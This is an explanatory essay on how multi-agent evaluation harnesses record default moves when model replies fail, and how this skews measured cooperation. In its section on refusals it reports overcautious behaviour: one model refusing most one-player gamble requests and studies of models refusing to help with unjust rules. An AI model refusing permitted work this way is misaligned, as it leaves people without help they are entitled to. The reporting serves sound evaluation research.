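# Output parsing failures and default actions in multi-agent evaluation harnesses

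## How does a model's reply become a recorded move?

A multi-agent evaluation is a test in which two or more AI models act in a shared setting while researchers measure whether they cooperate, exploit each other, keep agreements or fail to reach any. Many of these tests are simple games, because a game assigns a known payoff to every choice. Language models produce text, so software has to convert each reply into a move. Sometimes it can't, because the reply is cut off, is in the wrong format or contains no decision. Many programs then enter a preset move and continue the game. In studies of cooperation, that move is often the hostile one, so a technical fault can be recorded as aggression.

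Researchers are interested in these tests because AI agents may come to trade, negotiate and manage resources for people whose interests differ. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of what can go wrong between such agents, calls for more evaluations of how well models cooperate. Some of the tests are already large. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, covers 29,571 games and 944 submitted agents. At that scale, researchers base most of their conclusions on what the software recorded.

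### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each scores 3. If both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators.

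Researchers usually repeat the game so that players can respond to earlier moves. An episode is one complete play of all the rounds. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses episodes of ten rounds. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) uses the same payoffs over fifteen rounds, without telling the models when the game will end. Not knowing the end can make it rational to cooperate as long as the other player does. A purely self-interested player who knows which round is last has no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start.

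The public goods game extends the same tension to a group. Each of N players starts with an endowment e and puts some amount c of it into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by a factor α and splits the result equally, so player i ends with

payoff = e − cᵢ + (α / N) × (sum of all contributions).

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) explains that the dilemma arises when α lies between 1 and N, because each contributed unit then returns more than one unit to the group but less than one to the contributor. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players receive 20 units each per round, and each unit in the pot returns 0.4 to every player. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player defects by contributing nothing while the other three contribute everything, the defector ends with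 44 and the others with 24.

The third game is a two-party negotiation over a price. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) formalises a version in which the buyer has a private maximum b, the seller has a private minimum s, and the two alternate offers. Agreement at price p gives the buyer b − p and the seller p − s. Without agreement, both get nothing. If the buyer would pay up to 60 and the seller would accept as little as 40, any price strictly between the two leaves both better off than no deal, and failing to agree forfeits a combined gain of 20. The usual summary statistic is the deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement.

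### From prompt to record

The harness is the software that prompts the models, reads their replies, applies the game's rules and stores the results. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers by the AI company, uses "evaluation harness" in much this sense and keeps "agent harness" for the software that lets a model act as an agent in the first place.)

Each round starts with a prompt that gives the rules, usually the history so far, and the required answer format. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), the prompt for a ten-player public goods game requires a reply in JSON, a plain-text format made of labelled fields. The reply must contain only a whole number from 0 to 20 and a reason of at most 12 words.

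The model then generates its reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) until it finishes or reaches an output limit. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and a provider may hide that reasoning but still count it against the limit. OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that a reply can therefore stop before any visible text appears, and advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting. A move in one of these games takes perhaps a dozen tokens, so a limit sized to fit the visible answer leaves very little room for the reasoning.

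The harness then passes the model's text to a parser, which extracts the move. Parsers differ a good deal in how thoroughly they search the text. The poker simulator in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) first tries to read the whole reply as JSON and, if that fails, takes the first JSON object in it, so the move can still be recorded when the model surrounds it with explanation. In free-form bargaining, the parser may itself be a language model. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) uses a second model to label each buyer message as acceptance, rejection or a wish to continue.

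A move that the parser can read may still be illegal, such as a contribution of 25 from an endowment of 20. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, a buyer may not accept its own previous offer or bid lower than it did in the previous round. *MINDGAMES* formalizes this by defining a set of admissible actions for each game state and treating anything else a model writes as invalid.

A reply fails when the harness gets no legal move from it, whatever the cause. The harness can't compute payoffs from one player's move alone, so it has to ask again, drop the round, or record a default action, which is a move it enters in place of the failed reply. Ye and colleagues retry once and then record a defection. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), a study of coordination games, also retries once, but if the second reply fails, its harness flags the round as a parsing failure and excludes it from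 every reported statistic. The harness never guesses a move from keywords.

Ye and colleagues call their fallback conservative because it avoids dropping failed episodes and keeps the set of actions fixed. That description fits the fallback's effect on the sample. It fits the effect on the cooperation rate less well, because defaulting to defection can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged.

Finally, the harness computes the payoffs, adds the moves to the history and builds the next prompts. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes this loop for a three-player public goods game, in which the harness queries every agent, parses each reply into "Contribute" or "Keep", appends the joint moves and payoffs to the history, and writes the next round's prompts from the full history. A default action in such a history looks like any other move unless the harness labels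 it.

### One round, followed through

Suppose two models, A and B, play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The output limit is 1,024 tokens, and the harness retries once before it records a defection. Both models cooperate in rounds 1 to 3.

In round 4, A reviews the history, considers whether B is likely to keep cooperating, and decides to cooperate. It reaches the 1,024-token limit before it starts its answer, so the provider returns an empty reply with a status of "incomplete". The parser finds no move, and the harness sends the same prompt again under the same limit. A's reasoning uses up the limit again, and the second reply is also empty. The harness then records DEFECT. B has cooperated, so A scores 5 and B scores 0.

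In round 5, B's prompt lists an unprovoked defection by A, and B defects in return. B chose this move, and the parser reads it correctly. A's prompt contains the same history, including the defection recorded for A, but A cooperates anyway. B returns to cooperating in round 6, and both models cooperate for the rest of the episode. Each finishes with 29 points instead of the 30 that unbroken cooperation would have earned.

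| Where one looks | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Log of raw replies, if the harness keeps one | For A in round 4: two empty replies, each marked incomplete, then the default action DEFECT |
| B's prompt in round 5 | Round 4: you cooperated, your opponent defected |
| Table of moves | Round 4: A defects, B cooperates. Round 5: A cooperates, B defects |
| Published cooperation rate | 0.9 for A and 0.9 for B |

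The last row uses the usual formula for an agent's cooperation rate, which Ye and colleagues define as the number of rounds in which its action was "cooperate", divided by the number of rounds. In practice, the formula uses whatever action the harness stored, including default actions, so A's recorded rate is 9 out of 10.

If the cooperation rate counts only valid replies, meaning those with a move researchers can recover from the model's own text, A rises to 9 out of 9 and B stays at 9 out of 10. This corrects A's rate, but it doesn't remove the default action's effect on B. B now looks like the only player that ever defected, even though it was responding to a move A never made.

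The example also assumes we know that A had decided to cooperate, which researchers seldom know. If A's reasoning were hidden, they would see only an empty reply, which is compatible with either move. They could establish that A's defection was not a choice recovered from its reply, but not that A would have cooperated.

Only the models' names and the course of play are made up. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found the same mechanism in their own data. A 1,024-token limit left Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, with empty replies for 1,498 of its 1,920 prisoner's dilemma moves, and their harness silently recorded each one as a defection.

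### Conflict, miscoordination and technical failure

A bad result between two agents can have different causes. In deliberate conflict, an agent chooses to harm or abandon the other. In miscoordination, the agents have compatible aims, but their moves don't fit together. In a technical failure, the harness can't extract a choice from an agent's reply.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with a driving experiment. They trained one model on American conventions for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian ones, which call for pulling over to the opposite side. Although both models were trying to clear a path, the pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the specialised training.

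Hammond and colleagues define conflict more broadly than the definition above. Their definition covers any outcome, among agents whose interests partly diverge, that lies off the Pareto frontier, where at least one agent could have done better without another doing worse. The invented episode counts as a conflict because both models scored 29 when both could have scored 30, although neither model set out to start one. Hammond and colleagues separate out failures that stem from agents' incompetence or vulnerabilities rather than from the competent pursuit of their objectives. But to apply that exception to round 4, someone has to know that the reply was empty, and the scores don't contain that information.

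The same ambiguity affects negotiation. Suppose a row reads "no deal, 0, 0" for a buyer willing to pay up to 60 and a seller willing to accept at least 40. The seller may have walked away to punish a low opening bid. Both may have been content with a price of 50, but each waited for the other to make the final concession until the rounds ran out. Or the buyer may have tried to accept, but the output limit cut off the message before the word "accept". The first is deliberate conflict, the second is close to miscoordination and the third is a technical failure. All three produce the same row and lower the deal rate by the same amount.

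Parsing combined with a default action can record many different replies as the same move. If the default is DEFECT, a reasoned decision to defect, an empty string and a garbled JSON object are all stored as DEFECT. Once the harness has discarded the text, no statistical method applied to the moves alone can reliably distinguish these cases. A model that defects in nearly every round against every opponent may prompt someone to look for a fault, but a thoroughly selfish model would produce the same pattern.

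A reader needs information from before the substitution to tell the cases apart. For every decision, Ye and colleagues store the full prompt, the raw output, and whether the parse succeeded, along with the action and the payoffs. With those fields a reader can count the failed replies and see which defections came from the harness. Anthropic similarly advises engineers running evaluations of any kind to read the transcripts of failed tasks, because only the transcripts show whether the agent made a genuine mistake or the grader rejected a valid answer.

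An error count misses replaced moves if the harness doesn't treat them as errors. *MINDGAMES* reports no errors in the 1,012 final-stage episodes of its three-player prisoner's dilemma, where the harness turns every invalid move into cooperation. The organisers attribute the absence of errors partly to that fallback. Their released logs keep the literal text of invalid actions, so readers can still count the cooperative moves that the harness supplied.

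## Why do some replies yield no usable move?

Kimi K2 Thinking returned empty replies because its output limit was too small for its reasoning. Replies also fail when the model uses the wrong format, the parser misses a valid answer, the provider's servers are overloaded, or the model declines to play. A harness can store the same default action in every case, but only some of these failures are evidence about the model.

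### Truncation

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models by reinforcement learning, describes a common cause of truncated replies. A researcher copies an output limit from an older setup, whose models answered immediately and stayed well below it. A reasoning model can reach that limit before it answers, and the attempt then scores zero even if the answer would have been correct.

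How often this happens depends on how long the model would have gone on if nothing had stopped it. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) calls that length L and the limit b, and defines the truncation rate as

ρ(b) = Pr(L > b),

the probability that the natural length exceeds the limit. The same limit can therefore be ample for one task and far too small for another. OpenAI puts the reasoning its models may need at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

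*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) reports how many tokens small reasoning models used when bidding in auctions, where they often worked through the available options one by one. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, four of the models stopped after a median of 980 to 1,390 tokens and reached the limit in at most 1.1% of decisions. With a limit of 1,024, which is within that range of medians, the Qwen models often ran out of tokens partway through the options.

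What the harness receives depends on whether the reasoning is visible. If it is, the harness gets a fragment, and a lenient parser may pick out a move that the model was only considering. *The Coupling Tax* measured how little such fragments are worth on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Under a 512-token limit, 31.8% of truncated replies yielded a correct answer, compared with 99.0% of replies that ended naturally. (The problems that ran over the limit may also have been harder.)

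If hidden reasoning uses up the token limit, the harness may receive an empty reply. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a study of text generation from curated documents, this happened in 42 of 234 replies, with a limit of 1,536 tokens. The rate can vary a lot between models. In *Same question, different history* (2026), with reasoning switched on and a fixed token limit, GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer in about 23% of cases and MiniMax-M2.7 in about 80%. After the researchers switched reasoning off for both models and raised the limit for MiniMax-M2.7, the shares rose to about 95% and 99%, respectively.

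### Malformed replies and illegal moves

Some replies are complete but still yield no usable move. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 34 browser games in which each move must be a tool call, a structured command that software can execute. It reports an invalid-action rate, the fraction of proposed actions that failed the harness's checks, and splits it into two parts.

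Some replies contain no executable call. In one example, the model writes in prose that an obstacle is coming from the left and that it should move left first. A person can tell which move it intends, but the harness has no command to run. In another, the reply looks malformed because the model opens a tool call and never closes it, but the reply was truncated when long reasoning used up the available tokens.

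Other calls are well formed but illegal. One model called a function to craft a workbench, which is reasonable in a building game but wasn't on the list of permitted actions. Another tried to click the mouse in a game that accepts only keyboard input.

Fifteen of the 18 combinations of model and interface had invalid-action rates below 0.1%. GLM-4.6V reached 8.3%, mostly because of missing calls, and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B reached 2.7%. Invalid actions are therefore a small problem for most recent models, but a large enough one for a few to complicate any study that ranks models against each other. The rate also depended on the interface. The Qwen model reached 2.7% only when it had to choose from named game actions, and stayed below 0.1% when it controlled the mouse and keyboard directly.

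### Parser misses

Sometimes the model gives a legal answer and the parser fails to recognise it. The clearest examples come from Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. They showed 21 models short stories in which one person, the donor, helps or doesn't help another, and asked the models to judge the donor in one word, "good" or "bad". There were 43,200 prompts. The models range from Llama 2 to DeepSeek R1, so the results are now dated, but the failures are still instructive.

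Their parser reads only the first non-empty paragraph. It scores the reply 1 if that paragraph contains "good" but not "bad", 0 if it contains "bad" but not "good", and 0.5 for "neutral". Any other reply is invalid. Llama 2 13B often produced invalid replies because it added an explanation. In the sample reply, the model rates a donor named Wei as "bad" and then discusses the qualities of "a good person". The parser rejects the reply because the paragraph contains both keywords, though a human reader would understand the verdict. A reply from Gemma 2 27B begins with the stray words "and nothing else" and puts "bad" on the next line, so a parser that reads only the first paragraph would presumably miss it.

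Pires and colleagues classify the Llama reply as a formatting error, which is fair because the prompt asked for one word. But the parser also failed, since the reply contains a legal answer that a more careful parser could have recovered. In a negotiation, this kind of failure can cause the harness to record a breakdown when the parties actually agreed.

### Service errors

A request can also fail before the harness receives any text from the model. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page of its developer documentation, separates these errors from replies that ended early. Code 429 means that the customer has exceeded a rate limit, a cap on how fast it may send requests. A harness that plays hundreds of episodes in parallel can easily exceed this limit. Code 500 means that the provider's server failed. In a time-out, the harness stops waiting before the reply arrives, although the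 model may still be generating it.

These failures can be impossible to diagnose afterwards. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a comparison of models on legal documents, reports one request to Gemini Pro that produced neither an answer nor a token count. The error record couldn't show whether the connection had failed or the software had failed to decode the response. The study separates this case from 17 replies by Qwen models that contained reasoning but no final answer, all of which had reached a 32,768-token limit.

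### Refusals

A refusal can come from the model's own text or from a filter that the provider runs alongside it. The first kind appears in the supplement of Pires and colleagues, which charts the share of unparsable answers for each model. The share was high for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 2 13B and Phi-4, while Gemma 2 27B had trouble only with some groups of prompts. These rates don't show why each model failed. Llama usually gave a verdict but said too much, whereas Claude declined to judge, saying the story contained too little information. Phi-4 also mostly declined, and its sample reply lists ethical considerations instead of giving a verdict.

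When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers stops a reply, the harness receives a successful response whose stop reason is "refusal". In an example from Anthropic's earlier documentation, the reply breaks off after one word with no explanation. A harness that checks only for error codes would therefore treat the reply as successful, even though it contains no move. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters sometimes block legitimate requests.

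Refusal rates for 2025 and 2026 models in social dilemmas, negotiations and conflict simulations are hard to find, but recent models do play such games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played the prisoner's dilemma with the moves labelled only as Option J and Option F, and cooperated between 1.5% and 71.5% of the time. Violent subject matter doesn't necessarily make models refuse either. Across 21 simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), frontier models readily threatened nuclear action.

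The best recent figures on refusal come from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to choose between a sure amount and a fifty-fifty gamble. Claude Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 none of 18,150. Their successor, Claude Opus 5.5, refused so often that the researchers left it out of the analysis. It refused every request in the condition where it was choosing for itself, even when the payoff was tokens with no use outside the game. In realistic scenarios, it refused 70% of requests about AI systems and 33% of those about human affairs. These are one-player gambles, so the rates may not carry over to games with a partner, but they show that a harness with no refusals under one model can have many under the next.

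### Model, settings or infrastructure

| Cause | What it mainly reflects | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The experimenter's output limit, relative to how long the model reasons | A status that names the output limit or the context window |
| Malformed structure | The model, sometimes the required format | A complete reply that doesn't fit the format |
| Illegal move | The model, or a prompt that leaves the legal moves unclear | A well-formed reply with a move the game doesn't allow |
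| Parser miss | The experimenter's parser | Text in which a person can find a legal move |
| Service error | The provider's servers or the network | An error code, or no response |
| Refusal by the model | The model | Text that declines to choose |
| Refusal by a filter | The provider's safety systems | A refusal status, often with little or no text |

The raw text alone is often not enough to identify the cause. An empty reply may have been truncated, but Anthropic's documentation also describes Claude ending its turn normally after two or three tokens without writing anything. OpenAI marks a reply as "incomplete" whether it reaches the output limit or a content filter interrupts it, and only an accompanying reason field distinguishes the two.

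The model and the experimental setup can also both contribute to an unusable reply. *ManagerBench* (2025) has models choose between two options, A and B, in situations where safety conflicts with getting a job done. Gemini failed to give either letter in 0.20% of cases. When the researchers limited its thinking, the figure was 44.51%, and they think the limit is the likely cause. That setting probably produced most of what they call the "evasion rate", although the name suggests a trait of the model.

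### Is a refusal a choice?

Some refusals look like decisions about the game. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), researchers offered competing models secret tools that would give them an unfair advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused, and all 40 of its sampled explanations appealed to fairness or the integrity of the game. The researchers concluded that refusal did not come from failing to see the tools' strategic value. Discarding those replies as failures would remove the study's main result.

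Refusals can also depend on what a request is for. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave models research tasks of differing value to AI safety. Refusals were concentrated in the tasks the researchers thought least valuable, and Claude and Kimi in particular responded to the difference in value. There is also a practical argument for keeping refusals in the data. If an agent refuses to negotiate for its user, the user gets no deal, so a deal rate that excludes refusals overstates how useful the agent is.

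Other refusals are much harder to interpret as decisions. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, about how much autonomy an AI system should have, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of requests when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the sure option first. A considered objection wouldn't depend on the order of the options. The researchers suspect that the refusals are reactions to wording, and they attribute them to a safety filter that gave no reason. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models refused 75.4% of requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or otherwise undeserving of obedience. In more than half of those refusals, the models engaged with what was wrong with the rule but still refused to help.

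Even a deliberate refusal differs from a defection, because a player who refuses to play takes nothing, while one who defects against a cooperator gains points at the partner's expense. Mikaelson and colleagues blur this distinction in their introduction when they describe Opus 5.5 as showing "more extreme risk aversion" because of its refusals, although a risk-averse model would have taken the sure amount.

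How to score a refusal therefore depends on the rules. In the price negotiation described earlier, either side can walk away, leaving both with nothing, so a refusal to bargain can naturally be scored as walking away. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no such option, but some versions let players abstain. For instance, both players might get 2 points if either abstains, which is more than they get for mutual defection but less than for mutual cooperation. In those versions, a refusal can reasonably count as a move.

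In the public goods game, how the harness handles a refusal changes everyone's score. In the earlier four-player example, three players contribute everything. If the fourth refuses to play and the harness records a contribution of zero, the scores are the same as for a deliberate defection, 44 for the refuser and 24 for each of the others. If the harness instead removes the refuser from the group and keeps the multiplier at 1.6, the refuser keeps 20 and the others get 32 each. Compared with removal, recording a zero makes the refuser a free rider and lowers each of the other players' scores by 8 units.

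*ManagerBench* is stricter and treats any refusal as an evaluation error, because every problem includes a safe option and a model can always avoid harm without refusing. This is defensible for a test of whether models can resolve a trade-off, but a refusal doesn't show that the model picked the unsafe option. The argument is also weaker when a game offers no harmless move.

Refusals need their own code, separate from defection and technical failure, with different values for refusals written by the model and those produced by a filter. Researchers can then count refusals as behaviour in one analysis and exclude them from another. Replies should be coded by what they do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of how models phrase refusals, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or do the reverse. A reply that objects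 to the game but ends with "COOPERATE" contains a legal move. Li and colleagues also distinguish refusals that cite ethics, company policy or a lack of ability. That distinction would be worth recording here, because an objection to betrayal gives the researcher different information from a claim that the model can't play games.

### Why failures are unlikely to be random

A token limit truncates the replies that would have been longest, so leaving out failed replies can bias a study's results as well as reduce their precision. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) capped the model Qwen3-4B at 2,048 tokens on four sets of reasoning problems. The cap truncated 93.3% of replies overall and essentially all of those on AIME and AMC, two sets drawn from mathematics competitions. In a repeated game, the rounds that call for the most deliberation may well be those just after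 a partner has defected. If so, a harness with a tight limit would lose the replies that matter most in a study of conflict.

Long histories probably also make unusable replies more likely. *The Copy Ceiling* attributes its empty replies partly to longer or noisier prompts, which lead to longer reasoning, but it did not analyze the results by prompt length. Ouyang and colleagues observed that weaker models are more likely to forget which actions are legal when the context is long. If a harness adds every round to the prompt, failures would then be more common late in an episode. That is also when a self-interested player has the most reason to defect, so a default action of DEFECT could produce a late fall in cooperation that looks strategic.

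Prompt language is a more speculative cause. Many languages need more tokens than English to express the same content. If a model reasons in the language of the prompt, a fixed token limit allows less reasoning in those languages, so a comparison between languages could partly measure truncation.

The evidence on moral framing is better. In Pires and colleagues' data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 both refused more often when the donor had not helped, and when the story left the costs and benefits of helping unstated. Pires and colleagues average only the valid answers, so their estimates of how these two models judge uncooperative people rest disproportionately on the stories the models were willing to judge. The distortion would be worse in a harness that recorded each refusal as a defection. A morally loaded version of a game could then show more defection than a neutral one because more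 models had declined to play it.

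## What do harnesses record when a reply fails?

When a reply fails, some harnesses record a defection. Others record cooperation, pick a legal move at random, treat the player as silent, declare the game lost, or leave the round out of the data. This rule can decide who wins, but researchers often explain it in one sentence of an appendix, and some give no reason for it.

In the three-player prisoner's dilemma in *MINDGAMES*, each player chooses separately whether to cooperate with each of two opponents, over five rounds. The payoffs are the standard 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a defector and 0 for a cooperator when their choices differ. The highest total wins, and tied players share the win. If one agent never writes a legal move, the competition's harness records cooperation for it. When the other two cooperate throughout, all three finish on 30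 points and share the win. If the harness recorded defection instead, the failing agent would win outright with 50 points to the others' 15 each, despite never having made a valid choice.

### The range of defaults

Ye and colleagues record a defection after one failed retry. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that measures how much small changes to a prompt alter cooperation, keeps the same rule. Their original study also simulates a social network. If an agent there tries to repost or answer something that isn't in its feed, the harness turns the attempt into an ordinary post or silence. The researchers map who interacts with whom using reposts and replies, so the map omits these attempts.

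An older study, *Helmsman of the Masses?* (Du and Zhang, 2024), used a different rule for each phase of a game. Language models played Werewolf, a party game in which a hidden minority of werewolves kills a player each night and everyone votes each day on whom to eliminate. When a reply failed at night, the harness chose at random among the available options. In the daytime discussion, it told the other players that the failing player "said nothing". In the vote, it recorded an abstention.

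| What the harness enters | Documented case | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Defection | Ye and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | Lowers the cooperation rate and protects the failing player from exploitation |
| Cooperation | *MINDGAMES*, prisoner's dilemma | Raises the cooperation rate and exposes the failing player to exploitation |
| A random legal move | Du and Zhang, night moves | Pulls play towards chance |
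| Silence or abstention | Du and Zhang, discussion and votes | Makes the player look passive, and sometimes suspicious |
| A different kind of action | Ye and colleagues, social network | Removes links from the measured network |
| A skipped turn | *MINDGAMES*, some Codenames moves | Costs the failing player's team a turn |
| Loss of the game, or elimination from it | *MINDGAMES*, every game except the prisoner's dilemma | Lowers the failing agent's rating and raises its opponents' |
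| Zero for the whole attempt | The training setup in *What Broke & Why* | Lowers scores most where reasoning runs longest |
| Nothing: the analysis omits the round | *Byzantine Cheap Talk* | Shifts the sample towards situations that models can answer easily |
| Nothing: the organisers discard the game | *MINDGAMES*, after a time-out | Shifts the sample towards fast agents |

These are tendencies, and some depend on the model. For example, in a game with two moves, a random default pulls the cooperation rate towards one half, which makes a hostile model look more cooperative than it is and a friendly one look less cooperative.

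Random moves can also make a simulation look more realistic than it is. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on two networks of just over 600 players each. The agents varied less from one another than the people had, so the researchers replaced 20% of them with agents that cooperated or defected at random. On one of the networks, the correlation between simulated and human cooperation over time rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

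They added the noise on purpose and reported it. A harness that fills in failed replies at random adds similar noise without anyone having planned it, and part of a good match with human data could then come from parsing failures. (The two aren't quite equivalent, since failures would usually affect many agents now and then, not a fixed fifth of them all the time.)

In the same experiment, agents chose between GREEN (cooperate) and BROWN (defect), labels the researchers used to make the game harder to recognise. With labels like these, a programmer who sets the default to the first listed option may not notice whether that means cooperating or defecting.

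### The reasons researchers give

Ye and colleagues describe defection as a conservative fallback. In statistics, a choice is conservative if it makes the researcher's claim harder to support, so whether the label fits depends on the claim. Defaulting to defection makes it harder to show that models cooperate a lot, but easier to show that some change makes them defect, because any extra failures after the change count as defections.

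The follow-up does make claims about what causes defection. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time if the prompt described the player's character in plain prose and 23.0% if it gave much the same description as a bulleted list. Every failed reply counts as a defection, so failures could have made up at most 1.8% of moves in the prose condition but as much as 77% in the bulleted one. A share that high is very unlikely, since only the presentation of the character changed, but ruling it out would require a count of failed replies in each condition.

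The follow-up gives no reason for substituting a default move when a reply fails, though its design suggests one. Ye and colleagues use matched random seeds to compare conditions run by run. If they discarded a run because of one bad reply, its partner in the other condition would have no match.

Du and Zhang wanted to stop a bad reply from ending the simulation, since a seven-player game can't easily continue if a werewolf fails to name a victim. Their harness applies the same substitutions when a model picks an unavailable option, when the prompt exceeds the model's length limit, and when the request to the provider fails. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the moves alone, although the harness keeps separate error logs.

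A random choice favours no particular target, which is presumably why it is used, but a skilled werewolf loses more from a random kill than a poor one does. Silence also has side effects. In one of the Werewolf logs, player 3 "said nothing", which is the wording the harness uses for a failed reply, and player 4 later remarked that this "could be a sign of guilt or fear". The researchers list the remark among the models' hallucinations, as a confusion about time, but the suspicion was a reasonable response to the log entry.

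A default is easier to defend when the game already has one. In Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and conquest, a unit that receives no valid order holds its position. A harness that converts a garbled order into a hold is applying the same rule that applies to human players. This can still distort a study of trust. If an ally was relying on that unit to support an attack, the attack may fail, and the ally sees the missing support as a broken promise.

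The prompt for the prisoner's dilemma in *MINDGAMES* tells players that there is a default move. An agent could therefore leave its choice blank deliberately to play the default, and the blank would then arguably be a move. This argument is much weaker when the reply ran out of tokens before the model had chosen a move.

A harness that excludes failed replies avoids inventing moves for them. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* excludes the affected rounds and flags them, so a reader can at least ask what was unusual about them. The *MINDGAMES* organisers discarded games that timed out and did not log them, so nobody can tell from the released data how many there were or whether a few slow agents caused most of the time-outs.

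Experimenters who run online games with people face a related problem when a participant closes the browser. They can end the session, continue with a smaller group, or have a program play in the missing person's place. The program lets the others keep playing, but it would be strange to record its moves as the choices of the person who left, as a harness does when it records an unlabelled default action as a model's choice.

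### Outcomes and dispositions

A good argument for counting failures against a model is that, in real use, an agent that doesn't answer doesn't contribute. If four firms each send an agent to pledge money to a shared project and one agent returns an empty message, the project gets three pledges, whatever the cause. A reply that runs out of tokens leaves the buyer without a contract, just as a refusal to negotiate would. Anyone deciding whether to use that agent should want the statistics to include such cases.

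This argument is about outcomes, meaning what happens when people use a particular system as configured, including its output limit, parser and retry rule as well as the model. A failed reply is a valid data point for measuring outcomes, provided that the test settings resemble those of the intended use. For example, a failure rate measured under a 1,024-token limit is of little help to a firm that plans to allow 25,000 tokens.

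The default also has to match what silence would lead to. A contribution of zero usually does, since a player who sends no message contributes no money. "No deal" does too. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma often doesn't, because the abstract game doesn't specify what happens when a player gives no answer. In the story behind the game's name, the police question two prisoners separately, and each can either betray the other or cooperate with the other by keeping quiet.

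A disposition is a tendency to choose in a certain way, such as exploiting trusting partners. Many researchers who study conflict between AI agents are interested in dispositions because they hope to predict how a model will behave in situations they haven't tested. Evidence of a disposition has to come from the model's choices, so if the harness recovered no choice from a reply, the move it entered is evidence about the harness rather than the model.

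Suppose two agents cooperate whenever they finish a reply, but one always finishes and the other finishes in only eight rounds out of ten. If a missing reply hurts the partner, the less reliable agent produces worse outcomes and should score worse on them, but that doesn't show it is more hostile. The distinction also affects the choice of fix, because a higher output limit may help an agent that runs out of tokens but won't stop one from deliberately exploiting its partner.

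If a model tends to spend thousands of tokens on a choice between two words and run out before answering, that is a real shortcoming, and its partners may suffer for it. A failure rate describes this shortcoming better than a cooperation rate does, because the same model would probably also exceed the limit on a maths problem, which involves no partner.

In Du and Zhang's Werewolf study, when a Sheriff's speech failed, the harness announced that the Sheriff had said nothing. The study tested whether models could act as opinion leaders. The model under test played the Sheriff, who speaks last before the vote, and was scored on the share of other players who changed their votes to match the Sheriff's. Yi-34B scored lowest of eight models, at 0.037, compared with 0.151 for the much smaller Mistral-7B. Du and Zhang suggest that Yi-34B did poorly because it could handle only 4,096 tokens of context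 and might fail to reply as the game went on.

The low score is fair as a measure of outcome, since a leader that stays silent can't persuade anyone, but it is a much weaker measure of how persuasive the model's arguments were when it made them. These models are long out of date, but the same ambiguity arises with any model that sometimes fails to speak.

Even the moves a model actually chooses are incomplete evidence of its disposition. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *M3-BENCH* that an agent may cooperate for several rounds and then exploit the trust it has built. Their benchmark of 24 games therefore scores the model's stated reasons and messages as well as its moves. In the most complex games, DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale scored 94.0 for reasoning but only 58.0 for communication. This approach gives a fuller picture of replies that succeed, but it can't do much for an empty reply,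 which contains no reasons or messages to score.

In2AI, a team in the *MINDGAMES* competition, built a similar distinction into its training. In the word game Codenames, one player gives a clue and a teammate guesses words from it. If the clue is valid but the harness can't parse the teammate's guess, In2AI drops the clue from training because there are no guesses to judge it by. It keeps the failed guess and penalizes it, which teaches the model to follow the format.

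### One competition, four sets of rules

The competition shows on a large scale how different rules affect results. Its 76 teams entered 944 agents, which played 25,307 games on an open online ladder and 4,264 in a final stage, where submissions were frozen and ratings started over. One division allowed only open-weight models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the other had no size limit. The agents played four games, each of which handled invalid moves differently.

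| Game | What the players do | What happens after an invalid move | Final-stage games with a recorded error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Three players talk, then cooperate or defect | The harness substitutes cooperation | 0% |
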